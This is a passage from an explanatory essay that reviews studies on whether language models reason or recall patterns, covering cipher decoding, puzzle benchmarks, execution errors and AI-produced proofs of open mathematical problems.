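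- **Memorisation** would help most with a shift of 13, which turns "CAT" into "PNG". Internet forums use this shift to hide spoilers, so it is by far the most common one online, although no other shift takes more steps.
- **Relying on probability** would favour real words. "FDT" decodes to "CAQ", but a model drawn to likely text might write "CAT".

The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 on seven-letter strings and found signs of all three. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy generally fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, with a spike at 13. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70 of 100 common words, such as "mariner", but 26 of 100 improbable strings, such as "xcbrouw".

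GPT-4 wrote down one decoded letter at a time and then gave the whole word. The table shows how often, out of 100 strings, the letters were right and the final answer was wrong, or the reverse.

| | Shift of 4, common words | Shift of 4, improbable strings | Shift of 13, common words | Shift of 13, improbable strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters, right answer | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Right letters, wrong answer | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

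GPT-4 often recovered from mistakes in its letters when the answer was a common word. It did so more often at a shift of 13, perhaps because it could also recall the answer without using the steps. When the answer was improbable, it sometimes wrote the right letters and then changed them. Preferring a real word can be sensible, since a person who had written C, A, Q might also suspect a slip, but a careful person would work out the last letter again before changing it.

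GPT-4 still needed to write out the letters in its steps. When it had to replace each one with an asterisk, it did about as badly as it did without any steps, scoring zero at most shifts. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers, so it could do the arithmetic but did not fully carry the skill over to the alphabet.

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined memorisation with noisy, probabilistic reasoning. They studied only one task, and the models they tested predate today's reasoning models. Still, GPT-4 seems to have both reasoned and remembered on the same word, which is a good reason not to assume that a model must be doing only one or the other.

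### Rules learned from scratch

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models so that they would know what the training data contained. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns "APPLE" into "NCCYR". The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives "PPLEA". Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models wrote down the intermediate result before the answer.

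On pairs of operations from their training, the models were right every time. But when they had seen every pair except moving the first letter to the end twice, they got that pair right only 0.01 per cent of the time. They tended to apply the most similar pair from their training instead. A model doing this, if asked to shift each letter of "APPLE" 13 places through the alphabet twice, would correctly write "NCCYR" but then move the first letter to the end, giving "CCYRN". The right answer is "APPLE", because two shifts of 13 bring every letter back to where it started.

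In another test, models had learned the two different operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every answer right, but all their written steps were wrong. "APPLE" becomes "CCYRN" in either order, so the models could keep using the order they had learned and still reach the right answer.

Other changes caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps did not extend the method to problems with a different number. Inserting a meaningless token also led to mistakes. Yet the models adapted quickly to a new pair of operations after further training on data in which that pair made up just 0.015 per cent.

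Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data. They support this with a theorem:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected error on new problems, and R_train is the average error on the n training examples. B is the largest possible error on one problem, and δ is the accepted risk that the inequality fails. Δ measures how different the new problems are from the training ones. It ranges from 0, when the mix of problems is the same, to 1, when the two sets don't overlap.

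The theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, so it provides less support than it seems to. When Δ is 1, the bound is at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible error. The theorem is therefore consistent with a model failing on entirely new problems, but does not imply that it will. A model that had learned the right rule would make no mistakes and still satisfy the inequality.

Some of the tests were also impossible to solve by reasoning. Models trained only on the letter shift scored zero on problems that included the other operation, but nothing in their training had shown them what its symbol meant, and a person would have had to guess too. The score of 0.01 per cent is much better evidence, because the models that got it had practised both operations.

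In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke raises broader objections to the paper. He argues that reasoning involves choosing between options, and that a model needs natural language to write something like "wait" and change course. By this standard, shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning. He also considers a model of about 600,000 parameters too small to be informative, and notes that the paper does not examine how well people reason outside their own fields.

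The objection about size is now weaker. The revised paper reports similar results in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that the researchers trained further on the letter problems. Llama and Qwen had learned natural language, but the problems still didn't require them to use it. Heavy training on a few patterns may also teach a model to expect only those patterns. Zhao and colleagues accept that their letter problems lack much of the richness of natural language.

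Their paper also gives an example from an ordinary chatbot, a Gemini model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, it worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro got this question right. Leap years are a familiar subject, so these correct answers are not evidence that reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems, but they suggest that the contradiction was a fault of one model rather than of language models in general.

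### Procedures in the training text

Large models have much more to generalise from than two operations on letters. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) examines what they use. The researchers searched 2.5 billion tokens of two models' training text for the documents that most influenced the models' answers. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters.

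The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. But for simple mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on the answers to other problems of the same type. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution, for example with a formula or some code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining procedures rather than retrieving answers.

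For ciphers, a page explaining how to count back through the alphabet would help with all 25 shifts, while a list of words encoded with a shift of 13 would help only with that shift. People learn from worked examples in much the same way, so a model that relies on procedures in its training text could still be reasoning. But the tasks were simple, and a model that can apply a procedure to new numbers may be unable to devise one that nobody has written down.

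*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that models can learn ways of manipulating information separately from facts. The researchers first trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Training on the abstract data improved the models' later learning, although that data contained no facts about the world.

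### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved checkers and blocks.

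The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on puzzles up to a certain size, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Around the point of failure, they wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they were well under the length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

Solution length alone can't explain the failures. Claude made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves, even when the whole solution took only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models may have seen few of them.

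Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments for the models' failures in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi might not fit within the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, and Claude's limit was 64,000.

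The first criticism was right, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible crossings and stacks of more than 12 disks. The second doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, where a full solution would take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit but suggests that they chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

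When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they did very well, though he ran only a few trials. The models evidently had the general method in some form. But such programs are common in textbooks, so the models may have reproduced one.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time so that output limits could not cause failures, but the model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi from about 8 disks. It solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed and the boat held four people. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It also had little difficulty with a boat for two, although the models Apple tested had mostly failed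 the three-pair version. So at least some of the failures came from particular models rather than from the puzzle.

### Having a plan and carrying it out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suggest that the models in Apple's study had the right plan but made mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The number of moves it can make with a 50 per cent chance of no errors is then

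H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of making about 69 moves without an error. At 99.9 per cent, the figure is about 693 moves. To have an even chance of completing the 255 moves for 8 disks, a model must get each move right about 99.7 per cent of the time. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when researchers score only complete solutions.

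To test execution without planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and told them at each turn which word's number to add to a running total. Most models got the first addition right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50 per cent chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns.

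The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the formula overestimates how well they do. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. In a single turn, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

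This helps to explain why the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt contained the method, since they could still make mistakes while following it. A person who loses track at move 40 of the Tower of Hanoi may still understand the puzzle. The models' tendency to make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones is a bigger problem for the comparison with writers. A writer who notices an error has a reason to check what follows, whereas these models seem to have continued the pattern of errors.

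### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In 2026, AI companies announced solutions to a series of open problems in mathematics, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The program can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem or whether the result matters. Mathematicians still have to judge both, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI's Astra model produced ten such results.

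Announcements also tend to leave out failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Astra had failed on other major problems, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had failed on or how much help people had given. Readers therefore can't work out a success rate.

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in September 2026, includes failures as well as successes in its results. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from a list of 652 open ones associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on its own, with a budget of $300 per problem. They tested five AI systems, one of which, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent).

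By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without a model, so it doesn't measure AI performance. All the solutions came after the tested models' published training cutoffs, so those models could not have learned them in training. Astra's two solutions are good evidence that its reasoning can carry over to unfamiliar problems, but its 66 failures show that it can't yet do this reliably on hard problems with a limited budget.

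The solutions also differ in how much new thinking they required. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in under an hour, with 64 copies working in parallel. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Bloom calls the proof short and elementary and traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper not cited in the proof. He suspects that people tried the obvious approach, saw it fail and gave up, while the model kept trying small variations.

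Combining known ideas in a new way is still transfer, and much of human mathematics works this way. The missing citation matters more for the comparison with writers, because a reader of the proof could easily think the model came up with a strategy it had found in the literature.

A counterexample settles a conjecture, but it can be weaker evidence of reasoning than a proof, because finding one may take more searching than argument. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that one of the company's models had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says he would expect this of AI, because machines can check many more polynomials than people can.

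The claims have since become larger. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reports OpenAI's claim to have solved one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered a claimed proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Headlines that AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* collected in early December attribute a Lean proof to Alpöge and Claude and report that it passed a check within 48 hours. The institute that awards the prize had not decided who, if anyone, should receive it.

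Mathematicians need time to check such claims. In late November, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* that they were still trying to work out whether AI had solved one old problem. If the Riemann proof holds up, it will be harder to argue that models succeed only where people overlooked something easy. It would also matter which ideas came from Claude and which from Alpöge.

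### From proofs to essays

If a model writes a valid proof for a problem that really was open, it can't have simply repeated a solution from its training text, which is the simplest form of pattern completion. The proof also can't be fluent nonsense, because each step follows from earlier ones. A long proof is unlikely to come from blind trial and error, since there are far too many possible sequences of steps. The model must have been much better than chance at choosing promising ones.

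A proof that passes a checker does not show how the model chose its steps. The model can make many attempts and use the checker to discard the bad ones, so the finished proof can be sound even if most of the attempts were not. On Boghossian's account, inference also requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, and the proof does not show whether the model did. One way to learn more would be to remove an assumption from the theorem and ask the model which parts of the proof no longer work. A model that had only found a sequence of steps that passed the checker might have trouble identifying those parts.

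Models do less well when there is no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task on their own. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

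Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have favoured answers like their own. Still, the contrast with mathematics is plausible. An agent can test whether its code runs, but no program can test whether an experiment answers the question or whether a different explanation fits the results better. Human researchers have to make these judgments too, and often disagree about them.

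An essay is more like these research questions than like a proof in Lean. No program can check whether the inconvenience to shopkeepers outweighs a reduction in accidents, so a model can't produce a thousand essays and keep the one that passes. This may also partly explain why written reasoning has improved models' scores much less in writing than in mathematics. Success with new proofs therefore makes it more plausible that a model can reason about the main street, but does not show that it does.

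Researchers could test transfer in prose by changing the facts so that the usual arguments no longer fit. If all the town's shops backed onto a canal and received their goods by boat, the standard objection about delivery vans would be irrelevant, but closing the street might bring more people to the canal path and get in the way of unloading. A model completing the pattern of an opinion piece might still promise to let vans in before ten, while one reasoning from the facts should drop the vans and might notice the problem on the path. People would need to write about the same town for comparison, since some of them would probably mention the vans too.
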